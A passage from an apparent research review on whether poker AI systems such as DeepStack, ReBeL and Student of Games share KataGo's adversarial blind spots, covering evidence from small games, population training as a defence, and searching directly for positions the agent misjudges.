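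A poker network is probably less likely to have a blind spot like KataGo's. The pot size affects the value of every hand, so the network can't learn to ignore it, as KataGo's network seems to have done with the superko rule. DeepStack's varied training positions should also reduce the risk. ReBeL and Student of Games learn mainly from self-play, which is closer to KataGo's training, although ReBeL adds random actions.

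Student of Games seems the most exposed of the three to very large bets because it trained with a narrow range of raises. A value learned from self-play estimates the result under that kind of play, which can differ from the position's true value, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* notes of its chess network.

Poker agents that play without search resemble KataGo in this comparison, because their reply to an odd bet comes entirely from what the network learned. KataGo without search lost every game to its attacker. There is some evidence from small poker games. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a self-play agent's available actions. In the largest version of Leduc hold'em, with 5,531 states, choosing which actions to remove gave the adversary 4.8 times the advantage of removing them at random, and the agents didn't recover with more training. This is only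 indirect evidence about unusual bets, because a poker opponent can't take away a player's legal actions.

Both Go teams suggested training against a population of strategies as a defense. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong agents, deliberately weak strategies and its own past versions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies from two population-training methods in another two-player game. They were harder to exploit than a policy pretrained alone, but a newly trained attacker still won more than half its games against each of them. Training against varied opponents will probably reduce a poker agent's weaknesses without removing them.

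Developers could also look for bad evaluations directly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations in which an agent plays badly. A poker version could vary the pot, stacks and ranges at the start of the turn and compare the network's values with those from solving the rest of the hand. Solving one such position takes little computing time, so developers could measure the network's error there, whereas no one can compute the true value of a full-board position in the middle of a Go game.
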